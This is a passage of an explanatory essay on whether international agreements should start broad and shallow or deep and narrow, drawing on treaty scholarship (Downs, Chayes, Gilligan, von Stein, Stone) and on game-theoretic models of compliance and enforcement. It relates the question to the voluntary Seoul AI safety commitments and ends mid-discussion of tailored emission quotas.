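# Broad then deep, or deep then broad: the order in which international agreements gain members and substance

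## What are the two ways to build an agreement?

International agreements differ in how many states belong to them and in how much they require those states to change. A convention on air pollution may include most of a continent and require its members to do little more than share measurements. A customs union may have six members, all of which give up control of their own tariffs. Founders who want many members and strict rules often cannot get both at the start, because states that dislike strict rules stay out or hold out for weaker ones. The founders can sign up nearly every state on easy terms and tighten the terms later (broad then deep), or agree on strict terms among a willing few and admit others later (deep then broad).

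The choice matters for AI because of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), a set of voluntary promises that AI companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. More companies have signed since. It remains an open question whether the promises now also change more of what the companies do, and whether a stricter pact among fewer companies would have been a better start.

### Depth, breadth and scope

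The depth of an agreement is how much it changes what its members do, compared with what they would have done without it. This definition comes from *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), by the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. They wrote that depth would ideally be the share of the benefits of perfect cooperation that a treaty captures, but they settled for the simpler comparison because it is hard to say what perfect cooperation would bring in any given field.

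Suppose a country has a tariff of 20 percent and would have cut it to 15 percent anyway. It now signs a treaty that caps the tariff at 12 percent. The treaty's depth on paper is three points, the difference between 15 and 12, although the tariff is supposed to fall by eight. If the country cheats and stops at 14 percent, the depth in practice is one point. These measurements rely on the 15 percent figure, which is a guess about something that never happened. Downs and colleagues suggested estimating it from the situation on the day of signing or by carrying forward the trend of the preceding years. In the example, the signing-day figure would put the treaty's depth on paper at eight points, while a correct trend would put it at three. They admitted that both estimates are crude.

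Compliance means behaviour that matches what the agreement requires, whether or not the agreement caused it. If the treaty had capped the tariff at 15 percent, the country would have complied perfectly and the treaty would have changed nothing. In *Thirteen Plus One*, a comparison of climate treaty designs, Aldy, Barrett and Stavins distinguish "participation", meaning whether a country is a party, from "compliance", meaning how fully a party carries out its obligations.

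Other writers use "deep" differently. Economists often call a trade agreement deep when it reaches behind the border into matters such as environmental and social standards. *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes* (Bodansky and Diringer, 2010), a survey of how treaties change over time, counts an agreement as deeper when its institutions gain authority, when it becomes legally binding, when its commitments grow more stringent or precise, or when it acquires stronger review. Most of these are better understood as possible causes of depth, because a binding and precise treaty with a court can still require only what its members already do. A text without legal force can also change a good deal. The survey cites a nonbinding United Nations General Assembly measure that did much to reduce driftnet fishing on the high seas. Bodansky and Diringer do think that legal form usually helps, since states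 will risk more when they expect others to keep their word.

Breadth is how many of the relevant states or companies belong to an agreement. Gilligan, in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, points out that countries that do not border the Black Sea are not needed in a treaty to clean it up. A count of members alone can therefore mislead. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar treaty on lowering tariffs, had only 23 members in 1947, but by Gilligan's figures they made up about 60 percent of the market economies of the time and a much larger share of world trade. Scholars can classify the GATT as starting small if they count its members, or as starting broad if they measure those members' share of market economies or world trade.

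Breadth is also separate from scope, which is the number of subjects an agreement covers. *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, by Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, treats membership and scope as different dimensions. NATO's membership changed when it expanded into Eastern Europe, whereas trade negotiators changed scope when they brought agriculture and services under the World Trade Organization (WTO), the GATT's successor. Both can grow together. The 1965 deal between the United States and Canada on trade in cars covered one industry, and negotiators later folded it into a wider North American agreement with a third member. Negotiators sometimes widen the scope to win members. The drafters of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, for example, offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. Bodansky and Diringer use "broadening" for growth in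 either members or subjects, so a reader has to check which they mean.

### The two paths

The two ways to build an agreement can be drawn as paths on a graph, with breadth on the horizontal axis and depth on the vertical. Both start at the bottom left, where there is no agreement, and lead toward the top right, where everyone relevant has accepted strict rules. The broad-then-deep path runs along the bottom edge and then climbs, while the deep-then-broad path climbs close to the left edge and then runs across.

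A simple example shows why founders want an agreement to be both broad and deep. Suppose ten countries emit equal amounts of a pollutant. If two of them cut their emissions by 40 percent, the total falls by 8 percent. If all ten cut by 4 percent, it falls by 4 percent. For the total to fall by 40 percent, all ten have to cut by 40 percent, so an agreement that stops halfway along either path misses most of that reduction.

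European and North American states took the broad-then-deep path on acid rain. They signed a convention in 1979 that provided for monitoring and research, and later added protocols on particular pollutants. The European Union took the deep-then-broad path: six states agreed to integrate their economies in the 1950s, and membership had grown to 27 by 2010. The climate negotiations began with a broad convention in 1992, which led to binding targets for a limited number of countries in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. They then stalled, and by 2010, five years before the Paris Agreement, governments had still not agreed on a second round of targets.

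Pace seems to matter as well as order. Climate negotiators modelled their timetable on the agreements to protect the ozone layer, which states built up in about five years, from 1985 to 1990. Bodansky and Diringer suspect that binding climate targets came before governments had learned to trust the arrangement, but they put more weight on the fact that many key countries had not yet made serious efforts at home.

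Real agreements follow less regular paths. The Montreal Protocol, the main ozone treaty, gained members and stricter controls over the same years, so its path on the plane is diagonal. Agreements can also lose depth, as when the Luxembourg Compromise of 1966 limited the majority voting that the European Community's founding treaty had provided for.

Bodansky and Diringer observe that few regimes (a regime being an agreement together with the institutions and later rules around it) arrive complete, and that most grow as their members gain confidence in one another. They support this with well-chosen cases rather than a count of regimes, so "most" is an informed judgement, though probably a safe one. Gradual growth does not favour either order, since the acid-rain convention grew mainly by adding obligations, while the European Union added both obligations and members. Bodansky and Diringer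 do not claim that gradual growth is best, and they wrote that a faster process on climate would be worth pursuing if one were possible.

### The main variants

Environmental lawyers often build broad-then-deep agreements out of a framework convention and protocols. States first sign a convention that sets a general aim and creates institutions and procedures. Later, once they know more about the problem and care more about solving it, they negotiate protocols, further treaties with precise obligations. The acid-rain negotiators wrote separate protocols for sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds, and in 1999 combined this work in a single protocol on several pollutants. A state that belongs to the convention can refuse a protocol, as the United States did with Kyoto, so the deeper agreement may have fewer members.

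A voluntary code can take the place of the framework. In the late 1980s governments set up a voluntary system under which exporters of hazardous chemicals and pesticides needed the informed consent of the importing country. In 1998 they turned it into a binding treaty, the Rotterdam Convention.

The simplest form of deep then broad is a small club that later admits more members. Its founders need to satisfy only one another, so they can write the rules they want, and newcomers accept the existing rules. The Antarctic Treaty began with a fairly small group of states that had research programmes on the continent. They agreed to keep it demilitarised and to set their territorial claims aside, and they admitted other states once these showed a serious interest in the region. The arrangement worked well enough to become the natural place to deal with new problems such as tourism, but Bodansky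 and Diringer note that its restricted membership also led to doubts about its legitimacy.

States can follow both orders at once by placing a strict inner agreement inside a wide, loose one. The European Convention on Human Rights, adopted in 1950, worked this way. Any state that joined could decline two provisions, one that let individuals bring complaints and one that gave the European Court of Human Rights compulsory jurisdiction. Many declined at first. The Court took eight years to come into being and another ten to find its first violation, and by 1970 it had issued nine judgments. States then opted in one by one as the Court became familiar, until every member had accepted both provisions and the Court was issuing more than 1,500 decisions a year. On the plane, the inner group started high and far to the left and moved right as it drew in states that already belonged to the wide agreement.

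Some founders write strict rules that take effect only once members account for enough of the activity being regulated. This protects early joiners, who would otherwise bear the costs while large outsiders carried on as before. The Montreal Protocol could enter into force only after ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. According to Gilligan, it came into force in 1989 with only 29 states and the European Community as members, but they consumed 82 percent of the world's chlorofluorocarbons, the main ozone-depleting chemicals. The protocol is hard to place on either path because, measured by activity, it was already broad when it took effect.

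### Where the debate came from

The people who designed the main economic institutions after the Second World War do not seem to have worried about this. The United States, which proposed several of them, wanted as many members as it could get. The International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with 39 members, about 89 percent of the world's market economies. Gilligan found no sign that the GATT's core members kept any state out for being too protectionist, and India, one of the most protectionist countries, joined in 1948.

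The European Community began with six states partly because others were unwilling to integrate as far, and a treaty that suited the reluctant states would presumably have been weaker. As other countries sought to join, the argument resumed as a debate over "widening" (more members) and "deepening" (closer integration). Supporters of deepening feared that each new member would make closer integration harder to agree on.

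Political scientists turned the European worry into a general theory in the 1990s. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) complained that scholars had studied why states want international organisations but had largely neglected how these organisations grow, including what standards they set for admission, in what order and how fast they admit candidates, and how expansion affects cooperation. Many organisations start with far fewer members than their designers eventually hope for, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that founders could rationally choose to start this way. They expected large organisations that had started small to end up deeper than those that had started with many members. This prediction assumes a breadth-depth trade-off, in which adding members forces an agreement to ask less of each. Gilligan later disputed that the trade-off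 holds in general.

Meanwhile Schmalensee, an economist working on climate policy, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. By 1996, in *Greenhouse Policy Architectures and Institutions*, he was using the labels "deep, then broad" and "broad, then deep". He applied the first to the negotiations of the day, which aimed at emission limits for industrialised countries alone, and he thought this approach was a mistake. He wanted as many countries as possible to join early, with targets that would not be burdensome on average, while they built up the data and institutions that stricter limits would later need. No serious effort to limit greenhouse gases can succeed without developing countries, so he might not have given the same advice about tariffs or weapons.

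Downs and his co-authors came to the subject through a debate about compliance. A group of lawyers and political scientists had found that states mostly keep their treaties, even though violations are hardly ever punished, and this made them hopeful about how much further cooperation could go. Downs and his co-authors accepted the finding but disagreed that it justified such hope.

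## What does high compliance with an agreement prove?

Downs and his co-authors called their opponents the managerial school because they treated a broken treaty promise as a problem to manage rather than an offence to punish. If the school is right, the founders of a broad, weak agreement have less to fear from tightening it later, because members will mostly keep the stricter promises too, and those that don't will need help more than threats.

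### The managerial view

Chayes and Chayes (1993) made the school's central arguments in *On compliance*. They proposed that states generally tend to comply with treaties, and that a state that falls short often has not decided to cheat. The treaty may be ambiguous, and governments may read it differently in good faith. A government may lack the staff, money or expertise to do what it promised. Economic and social conditions may also change in ways it cannot control. Chayes and Chayes added that a treaty does not need perfect compliance, only a level that its members find acceptable given what they want from it.

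On this view, punishment is usually the wrong remedy. Sanctions are costly, and usually only powerful states can impose them. Retaliation in kind is hard to confine to the violator, since a country that answers overfishing with more overfishing also hurts the countries that complied. The school favored better dispute settlement, technical and financial help, and above all transparency, because a government that expects others to notice a violation has less to gain from it.

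The claim that states mostly comply is less solid than it sounds. Chayes and Chayes presented it as a working assumption and said that nobody could verify the overall level of compliance, though other members of the school treated good compliance as a finding. One difficulty, which Simmons (1998) points out in *Compliance with International Agreements*, is that calculating a compliance rate requires counting the occasions on which a state might have broken a rule, and it is far from clear how to count them.

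Chayes and Chayes also knew that states can comply with a treaty that fails. They cite the International Whaling Convention, whose members kept to their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, explains that for most of the convention's history the quotas roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch. Some of the compliance may not have been real either, because evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch figures and may have gone well over its quota.

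### Why easy promises are easy to keep

Downs and colleagues explained their objection to the managerial view with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She finds few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She hasn't considered that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces.

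Governments seldom spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect to break, so most existing treaties are ones that their members thought they could keep. Each government then decides whether to join, which removes more of the likely violators. Raustiala notes that this makes international compliance quite different from obedience to domestic law, where a majority can impose rules on people who object to them. A high compliance rate among the treaties that states chose to sign is therefore poor evidence of how they would behave under stricter ones, which is what anyone planning to start broad and deepen later needs to know.

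Downs and his co-authors thought that many well-known agreements required little of their members. They argued that most of the early cuts in chlorofluorocarbons came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol, and they cited economists who thought the protocol recorded reductions that polluters were already prepared to make. They said much the same of several Cold War arms treaties. They were most critical of a plan to clean up the Mediterranean. Its members reached consensus by removing any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution then increased.

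### Depth and enforcement

This matters mainly because some strict agreements are harder to sustain than weak ones. Others are just as easy, because once governments have agreed on how to handle emergencies at sea or transfer money between banks, nobody gains by doing it differently. Agreements on tariffs, pollution or arms are often harder to sustain, because each state would like the others to keep their promises while it breaks its own.

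A small model with invented numbers, much simpler than the one Downs and his co-authors built, shows why depth makes this worse. Two states cooperate at depth *d*, which is worth 4*d* to each state per period. A state that cheats gains an extra *d*² in that period. The other state then suspends cooperation for *k* periods, during which neither gets anything, and afterwards they resume. Both states give each period half the weight of the one before it.

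Cheating does not pay as long as *d*² is no larger than the value of the cooperation that the cheat loses. If the suspension lasts one period, the loss is half of 4*d*, or 2*d*. The agreement then holds for any depth up to 2. Longer suspensions support deeper agreements:

| Length of suspension (*k*) | Loss to the cheat, as it counts it today | Greatest depth that holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 2*d* | 2 |
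| 2 periods | 3*d* | 3 |
| 3 periods | 3.5*d* | 3.5 |
| Permanent | 4*d* | 4 |

At a depth of 3, for example, a state gains 9 by cheating. A one-period suspension reduces its later gains by 12, but the state values that loss at only 6 because it comes later, so it cheats. A second period of suspension adds 3 to the loss, which is just enough to deter it. At a depth of 5, a state gains 25 by cheating and loses only 20 even if the suspension is permanent. The two states cannot sustain an agreement that deep unless they find another punishment.

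If both states know all this, they will sign only agreements they can sustain, and compliance will be perfect whatever the punishment. The compliance rate will be the same for a treaty of depth 2 between states with weak enforcement as for a treaty of depth 4 between states with strong enforcement.

The result depends on the assumption that the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. If the gain from cheating were only *d* instead of *d*², a one-period suspension would be enough at any depth. Downs and his co-authors made a similar assumption about trade. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs a punishment of two periods, and even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than 37.19 percent, although the countries care almost as much about the next period as about the present one. Downs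 and his co-authors admitted that their argument loses its force if such temptations are rarer than game theorists suppose, and that it is very hard to find out how common these temptations are.

The model also assumes that the injured state will carry out the punishment, even though suspending cooperation hurts it as much as it hurts the cheat. The managerial school was right that this is often doubtful. Governments may not even want strong penalties, because each expects to be tempted to cheat one day. Downs and his co-authors argued that this explained the GATT's weak enforcement. Political leaders wanted other countries to keep their markets open, but they also wanted to be able to give in to an industry that demanded protection during a recession. Founders who start broad and shallow may therefore have to ask members to accept penalties that the members themselves expect to suffer.

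### The evidence on environmental agreements

Rules on oil tankers show that management can be hard to tell from enforcement. From 1954 to 1978 governments limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. In 1978 they began to require separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet compliance was almost perfect. The managerial school counted this as a success for its approach, since an inspector can see a tank more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and his co-authors replied that ports could also turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and that detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Both explanations seem to be needed, because a port can detain a ship for a missing tank only if inspectors can see that it is missing.

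*Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) looked for the link between depth and enforcement in a larger sample of fifty multilateral environmental agreements from a United Nations register, all in force and signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or provided only for non-binding arbitration. Five had provisions too vague to classify, and ten specified sanctions, fines or enforcement under domestic law. Downs and two colleagues scored each agreement for depth in practice by comparing the situation at signing with published accounts of what the agreement had since changed. The correlation between depth and the strength of enforcement was 0.74, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

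That is a strong correlation, but Downs called his measure of depth "admittedly crude" and asked readers to treat the data with scepticism. Because he used the situation at signing as his baseline, he may have credited some agreements with improvements that would have happened anyway. Much of the correlation must also come from the difference between the ten agreements with clear sanctions and the others. Governments that already intend to make large changes may be more willing to accept penalties, in which case enforcement would accompany depth without causing it.

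Downs mostly used the figure to show that governments believe a deep agreement needs enforcement. To show that they are right, he would have needed many deep agreements without enforcement, and governments rarely write them. He could point to a few cases in which international fisheries commissions set ambitious rules with weak enforcement and their members often broke them.

Members of the managerial school had pointed out that international bodies rarely punish anyone. Downs answered that this proves little, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. Punishment would be rare whether enforcement were irrelevant or highly effective.

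### What the managerial school can say in return

The managerial school has good evidence that lack of capacity is a real problem. Simmons describes a project that compared how nine countries carried out five environmental accords and found that administrative capacity, meaning trained staff, money, legal authority and access to information, was crucial. Threatening a government will not make it measure its emissions if it has nobody who knows how.

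Downs replied that incapacity is partly a choice, because governments decide how much to spend on oversight. Ambiguity can be a choice too, since negotiators who cannot agree often settle on vague words so they can announce a treaty. If so, later talks to clarify the text will run into the original disagreement. He also worried that governments would comply less quickly if noncompliance brought them money. These answers are more convincing for rich countries than for poor ones. In the fisheries cases, the main violators were often developed states that could have afforded to monitor their fleets.

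Other pressures besides formal sanctions can hold a government to its word. A state that breaks one agreement may find it harder to make others. Campaigners and opposition parties can use a treaty against their own government, and in some countries courts can apply it. Simmons later argued along these lines in a book on human rights treaties. According to a review by the law professor Swaine (2012), she found that the treaties mattered a good deal, but worked mainly through local actors and much less through international pressure.

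The disagreement is partly about what "enforcement" means. Downs used the word for anything that leaves a government worse off for violating an agreement, including a damaged reputation, a withheld loan or retaliation on an unrelated issue. By that definition, a government that complies because it fears its voters is responding to enforcement. The broad definition makes his theory easier to believe but harder to test, and his figure of 0.74 covers only the penalties written into the treaties. The evidence that deep agreements need some kind of pressure to comply is stronger than the evidence that they need formal sanctions.

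A more ambitious reply is that shallow agreements can change what governments want. Officials who meet regularly and share information may come to favour stricter rules, so a treaty that changes nothing in its first five years can make a deeper one possible in its tenth. Downs accepted that this can happen but doubted that it happens often, and thought changes in technology and prices usually mattered more. American chemical companies, for example, had developed substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons and so had reason to lobby for the Montreal Protocol. He also saw no evidence that a lack of information keeps governments outside an agreement less ambitious, since information tends to reach them anyway through the press and campaign groups.

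Downs and his co-authors conceded in 1996 that new technology, prices, ideas and changes of government had done more for cooperation and compliance than all dispute resolution and enforcement combined. They still preferred to study enforcement, because policymakers know much less about how to change prices or ideas deliberately. That is a sensible reason for a policymaker to care about enforcement, but it doesn't show how much of the depth in existing agreements enforcement explains.

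### Separating selection from effect

Later researchers tried to measure how much of treaty members' good behaviour comes from the treaty itself. They studied Article VIII of the treaty that created the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A country that accepts the article promises, among other things, not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as an importer's payment to a foreign supplier. IMF members can choose when to accept it, so researchers can compare countries that have accepted it with those that have not. Simmons had made this comparison in 2000 and found that accepting the article made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

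Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed data covering up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had signed imposed restrictions in about 26 percent of the years observed, compared with about 76 percent for countries that had not. Much of the change came before signing, so this gap does not measure the effect of signing alone. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent during roughly the last four years before signing. The IMF encouraged countries to remove their restrictions before they signed.

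Von Stein compared the problem to a drug trial in which patients decide whether to take the drug. If sick people take it and healthy people do not, researchers cannot tell whether it works by comparing the two groups. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as a country's wealth, but a government's commitment to open markets is hard to measure and probably affects both whether it signs and how it behaves. Von Stein used a statistical model designed to correct for such hidden causes and concluded that the legal promise had little effect of its own.

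Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, disputed both her reasoning and her statistics. They argued that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. Usually only governments that mean to comply will sign, but some will later face a crisis they did not foresee, and those that have staked their reputation on a promise will try harder to keep it. They also argued that a government may remove its restrictions before signing because it intends to sign, in which case the early improvement is partly an effect of the treaty.

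The statistical dispute was about how much of the difference between the two estimates came from selection. For countries in the second year after their last restriction, Simmons had estimated the effect of signing at 27 points, while von Stein's model gave 13. Simmons and Hopkins reran von Stein's model without its correction for hidden causes and got about 16 points. The correction therefore explained only 3 or 4 of the 14 points between the estimates. Most of the rest came from other choices, especially how each model allowed for the passage of time. When Simmons and Hopkins compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, they got results close to the original 27.

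This does not settle the matter, because researchers can match countries only on recorded characteristics, and von Stein was worried about unrecorded ones. The 13-point estimate is also very uncertain. When Simmons and Hopkins reproduced it, the margin of error ran from slightly below zero to about 28 points. Signing probably did change behaviour, though by less than the raw gap of 50 points, and these methods cannot estimate the effect with much confidence. Simmons wrote in a later review that the methods for dealing with selection "involve trade-offs and are highly imperfect".

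The argument about early improvement also weakens part of the case against the Montreal Protocol. The cuts companies made before ratification may mean that the protocol was unnecessary or that companies were preparing for rules they expected, and the dates alone don't show which.

### How to tell whether an agreement has deepened

Compliance and depth in practice can diverge in either direction, as two of Raustiala's examples show. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its successor states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties because their factories had closed. Los Angeles has failed for decades to meet the standards of the US Clean Air Act, but the number of days it exceeded the ozone limit fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999. Raustiala thinks this drop was partly due to the Act.

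Occasionally a change in the law shows how people behave without a rule. When Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, the share of drivers going faster than 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 percent in the first months. The limit had restrained a few drivers, but most had not needed it. Such a clean comparison is rarely possible for international agreements. Researchers can use the signing-day figures and trends that Downs and his co-authors suggested, compare members with similar countries that did not join, or look for evidence of why governments made their decisions.

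To show that an agreement has *deepened*, researchers have to compare behaviour at two dates with what it would have been without the agreement. Suppose the members of a pollution treaty meet every target, cutting their emissions by 10 percent after five years and by 30 percent after ten. If they would have cut them by 4 percent and 27 percent without the treaty, its depth in practice has fallen from six percentage points to three, even though the targets became stricter and compliance stayed perfect. The same reasoning applies to voluntary promises, such as an AI company's promise to publish a safety framework (a document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models) that it had already planned to publish.

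## Does adding members make an agreement shallower?

The usual argument for a trade-off between breadth and depth is that reluctant states will sign only weak rules, which then apply to the keen states too. In its simplest form, the trade-off concerns the difference between what a larger and a smaller group could agree on at the same moment, so it does not depend on whether members or substance come first. Its strength depends largely on whether all members have to accept the same rule.

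### One rule for eleven states

Gilligan explains the trade-off with eleven states that pollute the same body of water. Each state has an ideal point, the level of pollution it would most like the rule to allow. State 1 wants the lowest level and state 11 the highest. Members vote by simple majority on one level for the whole group, and the middle member's ideal point wins because a majority would vote against moving the rule in either direction. If all eleven join, they settle on state 6's ideal point. If only states 1 to 5 join, they settle on state 3's, which is much stricter. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom used a similar model that required a two-thirds majority to study admitting members in stages.

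However, a weaker rule can achieve more than a stricter one if it covers more states. Suppose the ideal points run from 1 tonne for state 1 to 11 tonnes for state 11, and each state would pollute at its ideal point without an agreement. If the five keenest states agree to a limit of 3 tonnes, they cut their pollution by 3 tonnes in total, one from state 4 and two from state 5. If all eleven states agree to a limit of 6 tonnes, they cut 15 tonnes, all from states 7 to 11. The average cut per member also rises, from 0.6 tonnes to about 1.4. If depth means changed behaviour, the agreement with the weaker rule is deeper as well as broader.

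But all 15 tonnes come from states that lost the vote. These states can refuse to sign, whereas a district that loses a vote in a national parliament has to obey the law. For this reason, Gilligan thought bargaining was a better model of treaty-making than voting. He also noticed that, oddly, the single rule would let states 1 and 2 raise their pollution to 3 tonnes under the five-state agreement.

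### Different obligations for different members

Gilligan objected mainly to the use of a single rule for all members. Suppose two states care a lot about the water and a third does not. The first two can agree on low limits for themselves. Raising those limits would not attract the third state, which wants to keep its own pollution high but would rather the others kept theirs low. The two can instead offer it a looser limit that is still below what it emits now, and all three gain.

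He turned this into a formal model in which each state has a preferred level for its own pollution and wants every other state to emit nothing. A state's loss in each period is the square of the gap between its actual and preferred levels, plus the square of each other state's emissions. Without an agreement, every state pollutes at its preferred level, and all of them could do better by cutting emissions together.

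The states first bargain over a treaty. A state picked at random proposes which states will be members and sets a separate limit for each. The treaty takes effect if every invited state accepts. Otherwise there is no treaty in that period, and a proposer is again picked at random. Once a treaty is in effect, its members decide each period whether to keep to their limits. If one cheats, they all return to their preferred levels for a fixed number of periods and then resume cooperation. They cannot punish the cheater without hurting one another, because everyone shares the water.

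The proposer wants the other states to pollute as little as possible, but each state must do at least as well by signing as by waiting for the next proposal, and at least as well by complying as by cheating and being punished. The proposer therefore offers each state just enough to meet whichever condition is harder to satisfy.

Gilligan worked through an example with five states. Four prefer to emit 1 unit each, and the fifth, which is more reluctant to cut emissions, prefers to emit 2. One of the four proposes the treaty. He compared a treaty among all five with one that somehow excluded the reluctant state.

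| Pollution by | No agreement | Treaty of the four keen states | Treaty of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposer | 1 | 0.465 | 0.514 |
| Each of the other three keen states | 1 | 0.333 | 0.11 |
| The reluctant state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Everyone together | 6 | 3.465 | 2.182 |

Adding the reluctant fifth state makes the agreement deeper. That state cuts its pollution by a third, and three of the keen states cut further than they would have without it. Its cut makes the treaty more valuable to those three, so the proposer can ask a little more of them and they will still sign. The proposer does so, and because each extra cut benefits the other members, it can then ask for more again. It takes some of the gain for itself by relaxing its own limit slightly. Gilligan proved that in his model an extra member never loosens the limits of existing members other than the proposer, and that the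 proposer's own limit never rises enough to cancel the improvement.

Separate limits can make an agreement acceptable to a state that would reject any common limit. Suppose the reluctant state in the example preferred to emit 3 units instead of 2. Without an agreement its loss is 4, because it pollutes as much as it likes and suffers 1 unit from each of the others. Even the common limit that suits it best, 0.6, would raise its loss to 7.2, so it would reject any single limit for all five states. But if the reluctant state cuts to 2.5 and the others cut to 0.8, its loss falls from 4 to 2.81, and the loss of each keen state falls from 12 to 8.21.

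The model leaves out the large problem of free riding. In Gilligan's example, the reluctant state loses 0.74 inside the treaty but would lose only 0.55 if the other four went ahead without it, because it would enjoy the cleaner water without cutting its own pollution. It signs because the treaty needs unanimity, so a refusal would leave everyone polluting as before while the bargaining continued. Gilligan admitted that the unanimity requirement was a limitation, since real treaties usually take effect without every relevant state. His model shows that a reluctant member need not weaken everyone else's obligations, but not that such a state will join.

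*Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (Asheim and Holtsmark, 2009) gives a more hopeful answer on free riding. Earlier models had shown that broad climate agreements could hold if countries could only choose whether or not to cut emissions. Asheim and Holtsmark let countries choose any level of emissions and found that an efficient agreement, meaning one that can't be changed to benefit one country without harming another, can always hold if countries care enough about the future. The threat to punish a country that breaks the agreement is also reasonably believable, because the members would never all prefer to cancel the punishment and go straight back to cooperating. They concluded that countries need not choose between a narrow, deep treaty and a broad, shallow one.

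This result concerns which agreements could last, and governments might still never reach one. It also depends on governments being patient, which is hard when the costs of cutting emissions come before the next election and most of the benefits come decades later.

### When a common rule is realistic

Some agreements do need one rule for everybody. The members of the European Community adopted a common external tariff, so some had to raise their tariffs on certain goods. When the tariff on frozen chicken rose, the United States complained that the members were breaking their promises under the GATT and retaliated, in what became known as the Chicken War. The euro is an even clearer case, because countries that share a currency have a single money supply. Before adopting it, Europeans argued about whether a "hard core" of states should go first, and they set conditions on inflation and budget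 deficits for candidates. Gilligan suggests that these conditions may have been a way to exclude countries that would have wanted looser monetary policy.

Technical standards may belong in the same group, since a standard is useful mainly because everyone follows it. In most other fields, members can promise different things. The Kyoto Protocol gave each industrialised country its own emission target, the Montreal Protocol allowed countries to consume different amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals, and GATT members had different tariffs. Gilligan's formal result does not strictly cover the GATT, because his model assumes that outsiders also enjoy an agreement's benefits, whereas a country can keep its tariffs high against outsiders. He expected the result to apply there too but had not modelled it.

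Even European Union members stopped trying to write identical product rules in some fields and agreed to accept goods that met one another's rules. Gilligan thought they might have done this because the membership had become larger and more varied. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that the trade-off between breadth and depth appears when several states make their first trade agreement together, because larger groups have more diverse preferences. They expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements.

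### How the leading state changes the choice

Negotiators may prefer a common formula even when they could write separate obligations for each country. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, point out that international organisations often collect contributions according to economic size, and that trade and environmental agreements often ask for proportional cuts. A formula looks fair and saves governments from haggling over each country's share. Even in setting the Kyoto targets, which look like an exception, negotiators argued largely about general rules, such as which base year former communist countries could use and how much credit countries should get for their forests.

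In the model, a leading state chooses a level of effort and demands it from every partner. The burden of that effort is the same for each partner, but a large state produces more with it than a small one. If a partner shirks, everyone stops contributing for several periods. A small state that shirks avoids the full burden and barely reduces the benefit, so it is more tempted to shirk than a large one. The leader therefore has to demand less if it wants to keep the smallest states.

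Stone and colleagues simulated thousands of groups of states to see how the leader's size affected this choice. They held the partners' combined size constant and increased the leader's size from about a third of that total to half. In groups with many small states, the leader's demand rose from 1.80 to 2.86 on the model's scale of effort, and participating partners' share of the partners' combined size fell from 44 to 32 percent. In groups with fewer and more evenly sized states, the demand rose from 5.04 to 7.40 and participation fell from about 62 to 54 percent. A larger leader wants more effort from its partners and depends less on any one of them. Its threat to stop cooperating if one small state shirks is also less believable, because it would lose a lot by punishing a minor lapse.

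Adding members does not always make an agreement shallower, even when every member must make the same effort. In one hypothetical group, a leader that added three small partners to two large ones had to lower the effort it demanded of each member from 14.47 to 13.89, or about 4 percent, but the three extra contributors still left it better off. In another group, which had no very small states, the leader could demand more as the coalition grew, because each new partner made cooperation more valuable to the others.

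Stone and colleagues knew of Gilligan's objection and agreed that if the leader in their model could set a separate quota for each country, it would do better and every country would take part. They set this possibility aside because they wanted to explain why participation varies in practice. They added that their result requires only some limit on the leader's ability to tailor its demands, not strictly equal effort. This comes close to accepting Gilligan's logic while disputing how often it applies, and it does not explain why leaders can't tailor their demands more precisely.

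A leader can also escape the problem if it can easily deny outsiders the benefits of cooperation. In the model, every state then contributes, and large leaders are the most willing to bear the burden of exclusion. The open economic institutions that the United States promoted after 1945 fit this badly, since the country was then at its most dominant. Stone and colleagues explain that excluding potential allies would have weakened it too much in its rivalry with the Soviet Union. That seems plausible, but the burden of exclusion is hard to measure, so the model can accommodate almost any outcome.

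### Countries that exaggerate their costs

Tailored obligations are difficult partly because a government knows better than anyone else how hard it would find a promise to keep. McAllister and Schnakenberg (2022), in *Designing the Optimal International Climate Agreement with Variability in Commitments*, study an international organisation that wants to give easier emission quotas to countries with higher costs. It has to ask the countries about their costs, and each of them has a reason to exaggerate. An earlier model by Harrison and Lagunoff had shown that if nobody can check the claims, the best workable agreement gives every country the same quota, which brings back the breadth-depth trade-off.

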